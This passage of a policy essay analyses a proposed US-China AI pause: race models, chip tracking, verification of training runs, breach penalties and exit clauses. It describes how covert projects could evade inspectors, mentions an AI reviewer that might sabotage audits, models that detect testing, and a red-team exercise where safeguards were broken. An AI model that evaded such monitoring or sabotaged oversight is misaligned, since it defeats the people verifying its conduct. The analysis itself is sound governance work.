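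Being overtaken during the pause would also probably not be a disaster for the leader. Suppose the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for all 36 months. The follower would pass the leader's frozen models, but in the calibrated example the leader would still reach expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. In the model, the breakout still counts as a success for the follower. This makes sense if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's computer networks. If all that matters is who reaches expert-level AI first, the follower has much less to gain by cheating, and the calculated limit on how long the pause can hold hardly applies.

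Cooperation is not guaranteed even before month 18.9. If each country expects the other to race, each does better by racing too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. The calculation shows when an agreement could survive, but not whether two suspicious governments would reach one.

This recent working paper has a single author, who reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. The payoffs and the critical window are easy to check by hand, but the full catch-up path needs a computer. Other economists may find problems with the design that checking the calculations would not reveal.

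The price of monitoring covers money and staff but not the loss of security from openness that Coe and Vaynman describe. If that loss grew with the amount of monitoring, each country would accept less monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

### What knowing the lead does to a race

Inspectors would also show each country how far ahead or behind it was. Earlier models give conflicting results on whether that would make a race safer. These models don't include a treaty, and the countries or companies in them race and decide how careful to be.

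*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, from 0 up to a maximum, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus that team's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

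When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.25 means a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety. The leader cuts its precautions just enough that the second team stops trying to overtake it by taking even greater risks.

With two teams, enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if all capabilities are public. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and zero if neither team knows any capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only against another weak one. If capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks when their capabilities are close. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information can increase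 the danger, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. With luck included, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races public knowledge makes the race safer, because countries that are far apart in capability compete less and countries that are close gain little by cutting corners on safety.

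In one numerical example, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness becomes harmful when decisiveness reaches 6. At that level, their formula gives a country a 65% chance of winning if its lead in performance is a tenth of the performance it would give up to be fully safe. So openness can become harmful even when the better performer is not certain to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give two historical examples, one in which public knowledge of a rival's progress encouraged a race and one in which secrecy did. The Soviet Union publicly showed its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the United States could not see what missiles the Soviet Union had. The US Air Force thought it was far behind and pressed for a rapid build-up, but by 1961 the United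 States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the categories in their model, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

For AI, the answer depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. If so, inspections that revealed a small gap could make the race more reckless if the agreement collapsed. Otherwise, inspections would help even after a collapse, by preventing another mistake like the missile estimates. Bessent believes that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, which implies that the lead would be very decisive and makes openness look dangerous.

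Neither of these models includes a deal between the countries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model one in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for winning are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share. Their model measures the gap in discoveries rather than time, so it can't show whether six to eight months is in the right range.

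## Checking chips, training runs and research

Gan's calculation assumes that inspectors would eventually find a violation, and that they would find it faster with more monitoring. To detect violations of an AI agreement, inspectors would have to find the chips, check what they compute, and keep track of researchers who may need hardly any chips. Most verification research deals with what known chips are doing, but an agreement seems more likely to fail because of undiscovered chips or unnoticed research.

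### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests tracking each one from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Factories for advanced chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

Plan A would check chips through licensing. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this licensing to long-standing rules on foods such as eggs and milk. Some of this could start without a treaty, and the Institute for Progress recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) track American chip sales.

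Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors.

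The best public count is much less complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the owner of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%. It could match just 15% to a known facility, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others to an owner but would still have about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That is more than three times the share Plan A expects to miss.

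Governments should do better than Epoch AI because they can demand customer records and send inspectors. But a sales record doesn't show where a smuggled chip ended up. Feith gave the Senate smuggling estimates ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.4% to 8% of 20.2 million. Unless Beijing declared the smuggled chips, even the lowest estimate could account for nearly all of the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss.

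Plan A's more detailed estimate, with 80% confidence, is that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. By that estimate, expecting to miss 1.5% is cautious. However, the authors say they remain very uncertain, and members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects.

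American sales records cover only the American chips that China buys. Huawei keeps the records of its own chip sales, so Washington would have to trust them or inspect Huawei's customers. As Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips, the United States will lose information as well as leverage, so tracing chips is easier while the American lead in supply lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how each country would check the other's domestic enforcement.

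If records don't show where a chip is, inspectors have to look for the building that houses it. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Chips at the site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant that is unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
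| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can look for the largest of these sites without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace, and checking electricity records requires the power company's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check on building permits and company publications.

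The 10 MW limit for satellite detection comes from one public analysis. Its image-reading software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about four times as much computing power without using more electricity.

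Sites are harder to detect if their owners try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. If inspectors also tracked every new chip, they would need only one full search, when the agreement began.

### Checking what declared chips do

Once the chips are in declared sites, their owners report what the chips are computing and inspectors check the reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check these reports in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their methods would not by themselves enforce the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s. They think a complete version of any one method could verify an agreement, and the others would provide backup.

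**Security features in the chips.** A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could make the chip record its work and sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted material and releases only the result. An inspector could use it to test a secret model and learn only whether it passed. Limited versions exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some in a pilot with Anthropic.

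These features may not be secure enough to use between rivals. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so governments might have to replace millions of chips. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other country may have designed or made.

**Network taps** between the chips would copy the data they exchange, and inspectors would compare it with the owner's report. Owners could fit some versions to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes this idea furthest among recent designs. It sketches a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record the traffic in a way both sides could trust. Inspectors would still need a way to tell from the recordings whether the work matched the report and obeyed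 the rules.

Analog sensors such as power meters would show roughly how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the declared work on separate chips that both countries trusted, and compare the results. If they repeated a random 1% of the segments of a training run, they would have a 63% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 100 segments and a 95% chance of catching one who had falsified 300. These figures assume that a false segment always fails the test, but Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need ways to recognise code and data designed to pass it.

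The other three approaches are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which requires new technology. Whistleblowing and interviews work better when more people know about a violation and fewer are willing to lie about it. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's consent, but a government may have trouble convincing third parties of a violation without revealing its sources.

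| Approach | What it can detect | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | False claims about how a model was made, and unreported work | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable | Chip designs, and models if the security fails |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the report | Design and research stage | Models, data and code passing between chips |
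| Analog sensors and repeated work | Unexplained chip use, and false training records | Needs research, sensors and trusted chips | Little from the sensors; models, data and code from the repeated work |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that an employee knows about | Could start soon | Whatever the employee reveals |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Could start soon | Commercial and personal secrets |
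| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | In use for other weapons | Potentially anything |

The sensors are useful because a training run of a given size needs a predictable amount of chip time. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed at 16-bit precision. A thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, so they take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which the treaty draft bans new models. At the faster, low-precision rate used earlier for the treaty draft, the same run takes 12 days.

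A banned training run using 1,000 chips would fill a 1,000-chip data centre, so inspectors would easily notice it. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would use only 1% of the capacity. If the sensors were accurate only to within 1%, inspectors could miss a banned run every month. Larger sites are easier to find but need more precise monitoring. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's normal power use as an unsolved problem.

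Software can also infer what kind of work a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, it would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 jobs are banned training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the banned jobs and 95% of the permitted ones. It would flag 95 banned jobs and 495 permitted ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

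The 95% figure is also weak evidence of how accurate the software would be against an owner who is trying to mislead it, and accuracy falls when training is spread across several cloud providers. Research on deliberate deception is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the problem, citing recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips, including cases where training was concealed in work declared as inference.

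Inspectors need answers sooner when AI research moves faster. In Gan's main example, the leader has 12 months to respond to a breakout. Forethought warns that if AI has automated AI research, even a few days could be too long, because a violator might by then have finished a rapid series of improvements or copied its models and methods out of the data centre. Monthly inspections might be enough in Gan's example, but Forethought's scenario would require continuous monitoring and a quick way to tell false alarms from real violations.

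### Checking research

As algorithms improve, the same number of operations can train a more capable model, so inspectors would have to enforce a lower limit each year to keep capability constant. The table shows how far a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall if algorithms improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, or tenfold, which the Institute for Progress thinks possible.

| Years after signing | Limit needed at threefold progress | Chips for a 29-day run | Limit needed at tenfold progress | Chips for a 29-day run |
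|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 | 10²³ | 100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 | 10²² | 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 | 10²¹ | 1 |

Inspectors would already struggle to find 1,000 chips from outside, and no known method could reliably find every group of 37. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can permanently stop a given capability from being developed. They suggest it should instead let governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before everyone can build such models.

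Restricting research would slow this erosion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions. Scher is the treaty draft's lead author, but in this paper he leaves open which research governments should ban.

Small experiments are a serious problem for inspectors. A study of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is too little computing power to detect reliably. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and several of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. Researchers therefore usually need a larger test to learn whether an idea matters at the frontier, and inspectors are more likely to notice a larger test.

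Monitored data centres can help police research done elsewhere. Inspectors could review the code of each training run for methods that were not known before the ban. A covert team might still discover a method using a few chips and use it in a hidden data centre, but it couldn't use the method in a declared one without showing it to the inspectors.

Scher thinks automated review is the most promising approach inside known AI companies. An AI system would scan code and experiment records and report possible violations without showing inspectors the company's secrets. The inspectors would need proof that the system had scanned everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the review. They could also station auditors in the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

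To detect covert projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for the whistleblower's family. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for short-notice inspections, since it lets members demand one at any site in another member country. No member has used this right, so it is unclear how well it would work against a government that is concealing a violation.

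Scher expects a ban to cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would reduce threefold annual improvement to about 12% a year. A hundredfold reduction in the computation needed would then take 42 years instead of about four. Even an imperfect ban could therefore make a cap last much longer, as long as AI systems didn't replace the missing researchers.

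AI systems may eventually do most AI research, and inspectors would find it harder to detect copies of a program than a team of people. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people and with fewer legal objections, but only on chips they knew about. Scher warns that governments could misuse tools for monitoring human researchers to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research.

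In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one participant suggested limiting the supply of chips and letting research on algorithms continue, which he guessed could gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would find this easier to check. Plan A instead expands compute and limits some research, because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre.

### What a covert project could achieve

In one version of Plan A's scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the covert project has 0.25% of the total. About half of the total goes to AI research, so legal research has about 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

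The 500,000 chips are far fewer than 3 million, which would be 1.5% of the world's total. But Alexander also applies the 98.5% to each country's chips separately. If China had 15% of the total, as it did in Epoch AI's 2025 count by location, 1.5% of its chips would be 450,000, close to the number in the scenario. So the two figures are compatible if the 1.5% refers to China's own chips.

Tracing the same share of each country's chips would leave the leader with more untraced chips. If the United States had three-quarters of the world's chips and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, it would have 2.25 million untraced chips, five times as many as China. Smuggling might reverse this by leaving a larger share of China's chips untraced. Each government should therefore ask how many chips its rival could hide, rather than what percentage.

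A covert project of 500,000 chips could break any of the proposed limits. At the rate used in the earlier calculation, it would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, in 58 days. Under Plan A, legal projects would keep growing and the covert one would remain far behind. The same number of hidden chips would be much more dangerous under a fixed cap, because legal projects would stop growing.

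The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing quickly enough to win. Alexander says such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A reader found this puzzling, since Plan A's halt begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. One of the plan's authors replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and a covert project would have very little.

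Plan A's estimate is plausible if methods don't spread. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute works at 7% of the speed, so it would need 14 years to do one year of frontier research. If published methods tripled its chips' productivity each year, it would need only about four years. Both figures are rough, but they show that the estimate depends on how well the agreement slows the spread of better algorithms. The plan would steer companies towards improvements that are harder to copy, such as those that work only at large scale.

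Another reader objected that the model leaves out a sudden breakthrough in how AI systems are built. A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that such breakthroughs have rarely worked with much less compute than the frontier uses. This suggests that a low-compute breakthrough is unlikely, but inspectors could do little if one happened.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely somebody is to discover it. If inspectors and spies had a 20% chance of finding it each year, a figure invented for illustration, they would have a 96% chance of catching it within 14 years but only 59% within four. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to overlook. It would use about 650 MW if the chips were actual H100s. Chips five years newer might need a tenth of that for the same computing power, which is still six times the size that satellites can reliably find when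 nobody hides the site.

Low odds of winning might not deter a government that had other reasons to cheat. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit from Plan A even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. A government in that position would have little to lose by running a covert project as a backup, unless the harm from being discovered outweighed the benefits of the agreement.

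### What could start now and what could not

An agreement between two governments to shut down a declared data centre is the strictest rule and also the easiest to check, because the operator could cut the power to every chip from one place and inspectors would only have to confirm that it stayed off. Governments could also start tracking new chips, stationing inspectors in laboratories and protecting whistleblowers without waiting for new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that human sources could be in use within a year.

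Methods for checking chips while they continue to do permitted work would take longer to develop. Alexander expects the technology to be ready in one to two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says such checks appear possible "within a few years" with serious effort. The longer estimate seems more realistic, because the 2026 network-tap device was still a schematic design and the security features in today's chips are probably hackable. Even the shorter estimate is longer than the present American lead, so Washington can't wait for a deal before developing these tools.

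No known method can rule out a hidden site with a few thousand chips or find every researcher testing an idea on eight chips. Inspectors also can't establish the limits of a model's abilities, because tests show only what the model did during them, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Interviews and whistleblowing are the methods that could start soonest, but if AI becomes able to do research on its own, a hidden site will need few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview or to report it.

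## Writing the terms on stages, breaches and exit

The treaty has to specify what happens after inspectors report a violation, the order in which each side makes concessions, and how the limits end. The United States and China would want different clauses on each point, because one would be protecting a lead and the other would be trying to catch up.

### What each side hands over first

If inspection comes first, both countries reveal secrets before either has stopped any AI work. Either government could then leave the agreement and keep what it had learned, which is what the Soviet Union feared about the stages in the Baruch Plan. But inspection alone doesn't slow the leading country down, so the United States would probably accept it more readily than a limit.

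Plan A halts new training almost at the start, while the governments are still negotiating the rest of the deal. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 expects them to check the halt by verifying that chips run only finished models. This rule is fairly simple, but freezing training during the talks lets whichever government is happier with the freeze drag them out. That is more likely to be the leader, which has the better models. hardlyworking1 also warns that a longer pause gives someone more time to develop superintelligence in secret.

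China would want benefits early, and the United States could offer chips in instalments more safely than it could share research methods. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that access to American research and time to catch up would attract China for the same reasons they would repel the United States. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Reordering the steps can't remove this conflict, though small instalments would reduce what either side could lose at each step.

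Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their treaty all at once, and an appendix to the draft describes a staged path to the full agreement. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips. As engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips, the parties could permit more uses with fewer inspections. The prospect of these looser rules would give both countries a future benefit without reducing the United States' lead.

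Forethought also asks whether developers should get more chips or better methods first once training resumes. Plan A holds back methods and lets the number of chips grow. Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at first and letting methods improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. This approach has drawbacks, because better methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can read. A ban on new chips would also preserve the tenfold American lead in compute, so Beijing would have little reason to accept it without access to the methods.

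### Judging and punishing a breach

If the treaty draft's consensus rule covered findings of guilt, an accused country could veto the finding against itself. Taking away its vote would leave the accuser to decide the case alone, because there are only two members. Adding members would help only if both sides considered them neutral. The Netherlands and South Korea would have a strong claim to a seat because of their role in the chip supply chain. But they are American partners, and China would expect to lose the vote, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

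The draft partly avoids this problem by supporting each country's own efforts to check on the other. Neither would need a vote to conclude that the other had cheated, and as Baruch's critics pointed out, a great power can act on that conclusion whatever the veto rules. A treaty could still list the permitted responses in advance, so that declaring 200 chips late would not be treated the same as a secret training run.

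Scher and colleagues list export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans as penalties, and disrupting the dangerous project as a last resort. The first three should work against most countries. The United States could also stop selling chips to China. China could retaliate through trade, and its threats have already led Washington to shelve one export rule, but China has no comparable way to slow American AI.

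Finke assumes that neither country could shut down the other's AI, and concludes that the main reason to comply would then be reputation. A good reputation is worth most to a country that expects to keep trading with others, and he is unsure whether a country with advanced AI would still need to trade. If it didn't, the leader would be least afraid of losing its reputation when it had the most to gain from a breach.

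### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A would let each country sanction the other directly by destroying its new data centres. A country could also use the permissions that keep the chips running to impose a milder penalty, by switching off some of its rival's chips for a month.

The plan needs a mechanism like this because chips accumulate while the deal lasts. By Forethought's reading, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

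Destroying the new data centres would undo that growth. Each country would keep in storage, out of its rival's reach, as much compute as it had before the deal. The table applies Forethought's figures to a world that starts with 100 units of compute.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| In 2040, with the deal in force | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
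| After a collapse, if the destruction works | 80 | 8 | 12 |

If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would return only partly to their starting positions. The United States would regain its lead in chips but not in methods, which American companies would have published by then.

The table also shows why China might not carry out its threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could either destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or keep its chips and race. Choosing destruction would take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. Forethought considers this choice the weakest point in the plan. The economic damage from destruction would be certain and immediate. The governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild.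 Companies would lobby against it, a new president might not share the fears of the one who signed, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. When violations are rare, many alarms are false, so governments would be unwise to accept this arrangement.

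A third country at the frontier would make breaches harder to stop. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then stop a European breach only with China's help, and could not stop a joint breach by Europe and China.

The plan also needs countries willing to host the data centres. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of them there, particularly if the reason is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz replies that this would not be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Money might well persuade a government in peacetime, but the host would also have to accept an attack on its territory if the deal broke down.

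An American president would have a harder decision. Forethought thinks American forces would have to stay away from the country hosting the new American data centres, so that they could not defend the centres. The American share of world compute would fall from 80% to 35%. If the threat then failed, China would be racing the United States with the same methods and more than half as many chips. Forethought fears that China could win such a race, and wants versions of the plan that keep more of the present balance. It still thinks Plan A lowers the danger of AI taking over by more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. A president would have to share that judgement to sign, and Trump's and Bessent's statements suggest they would not.

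Plan A's supporters don't claim that the deal would be safe or certain to last. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. That figure doesn't measure how long the deal would last, since it could collapse without a catastrophe or hold while developers make a fatal mistake. He worries that any international deal might break down, for example when a new president takes office. That risk is also the plan's argument against a long halt.

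### Conditions for lifting the limits

A deal that survives also needs terms for ending it. Finke surveyed eight earlier treaties or groups of treaties and found none that stated a condition under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
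|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least about 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | No member has left, but some accuse each other of violations |
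| Ozone convention and protocol | No end date | 1 year | 198 countries joined the convention |
| START, on nuclear missiles and bombers | 15 years | 6 months | A successor, New START, cut the notice to 3 months; Russia suspended its part in that treaty before it expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
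| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | No member has left, but no nuclear-armed country has joined |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty itself says three.

He judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria, listed here from most to least important. A condition should track the real danger (accuracy) and leave governments enough freedom that they are not driven to cheat (sovereignty). Everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, and it should preferably have worked before. His ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives his ratings for accuracy and sovereignty, and how each condition could go wrong.

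| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is specified | Medium | Low | The limit may stay after the danger has passed |
| A date arrives | Low | Medium | Developers prepare for the date, and the country with better prospects in a race waits for it |
| Extraordinary events occur | Low | High | Countries dispute whether an event justifies leaving |
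| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | Medium | Someone who wants to keep the limit causes an incident |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | A country whose membership is essential refuses to join |
| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Experts and governments disagree about what is enough |
| A new body proposes conditions later | Not rated | High | The parties reach the deadline without agreeing |

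Better safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a limit, but it is hard to test. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

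Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. His model is the ozone convention, which began with research and left binding cuts until later, but he would impose the limit first and settle the conditions for ending it later.

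If the parties can't agree on conditions or an extension, this agreement ends. The party that expects to do better in a race, probably the United States given its tenfold advantage in compute, can therefore hold out for easier terms as the deadline approaches. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the existing limit stays in place if the parties disagree, so the party that favors the limit can hold out instead. China would have reason to prefer the draft's rule if it feared an American breakthrough, but not if it thought it could catch up.

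A large lead could make the leader more patient. Finke argues that a larger lead could let the parties put more weight on accuracy if the leader mainly wanted to reduce the danger. A leader that mainly wanted to stay ahead could use the same demand for better evidence to keep its rival under the limit.

### How much notice to require

Some governments might prefer a treaty with no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member could then generally withdraw only if all the members consented, if they had intended to allow withdrawal, or if the treaty's nature implied a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But a government that believed its survival was at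 stake would probably leave even if it had no legal right to, and the others would get no warning.

Finke's recommendation of four months' notice is based on the same scenario, in which an outside country that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free to resume before the data centre is finished. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave them bound by the treaty while the outsider overtook them. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

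The figure depends on construction times, which could fall, and on members having no earlier warning. If they tracked chip sales reliably, they would learn about the outsider sooner and could accept longer notice. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier.

Between the United States and China, notice of withdrawal has a different purpose. It gives the country that stays time to prepare, so that an open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout. This works only if the departing country keeps admitting inspectors and obeys the limits until its withdrawal takes effect.

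### A two-year pause that ends early

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when the two countries sign a two-year pause in frontier training. The United States has 80 units of compute and China has 8, as in the table on Plan A. In month 12, one of them gives four months' notice of withdrawal, and training becomes legal again in month 16.

The result depends on how many chips each country could run in the meantime. Under equal limits, each may have up to 80 units, and by month 16 China has bought enough to reach that limit. Under proportional limits, each country stays at its starting level, so the ratio between them remains ten to one.

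The short version of Gan's formula gives rough estimates. With a tenth of America's compute, China's own research runs at 32% of the American speed. If China was keeping pace before the pause, the other 68% of its progress came from the spread of American knowledge, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. With equal compute, China's own research would match the American speed.

| From month 16 | Equal limits | Proportional limits |
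|---|---|---|
| Both restart: American lead a year later | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Only China restarts: time it needs to draw level | 4.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Only China restarts: position in month 24 | China ahead by 3.4 months | United States ahead by about three weeks |
| Only the United States restarts: its lead in month 24 | 14 months | 14 months |

Under equal limits, the United States loses most of its lead within a year of the restart, even though neither country trained a frontier model during the pause. The United States would do better to leave early, before China had filled its allowance. China would find it difficult to fill its allowance by month 16, since it would need ten times its original compute. If its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent global rate, it would have about 39 units by then and need 6.0 months to catch up.

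Under proportional limits, China returns to the race six months behind. Even if it left in month 16 and the United States waited until the pause was due to end, China would not quite have caught up. It would therefore gain little from leaving the agreement, but also little from signing it, unless it was worried about the technology itself.

The parties could also start with proportional limits and raise China's allowance each time it passed an inspection. In Gan's main example, the response window must be at least 6.89 months. By the short formula, China could go from 8 units to about 26, or a third of the American total, before the American window fell below that minimum. The exact number depends on payoffs that Gan made up, but the example suggests that Washington could offer China substantially more chips without letting it match the American total.

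## Bringing governments to a first agreement

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed terms like these. By early December 2026 they had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An American official said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments would let anyone inspect a data centre or limit a training run, so the two governments are a long way from creating an international authority.

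### From Geneva to Shenzhen

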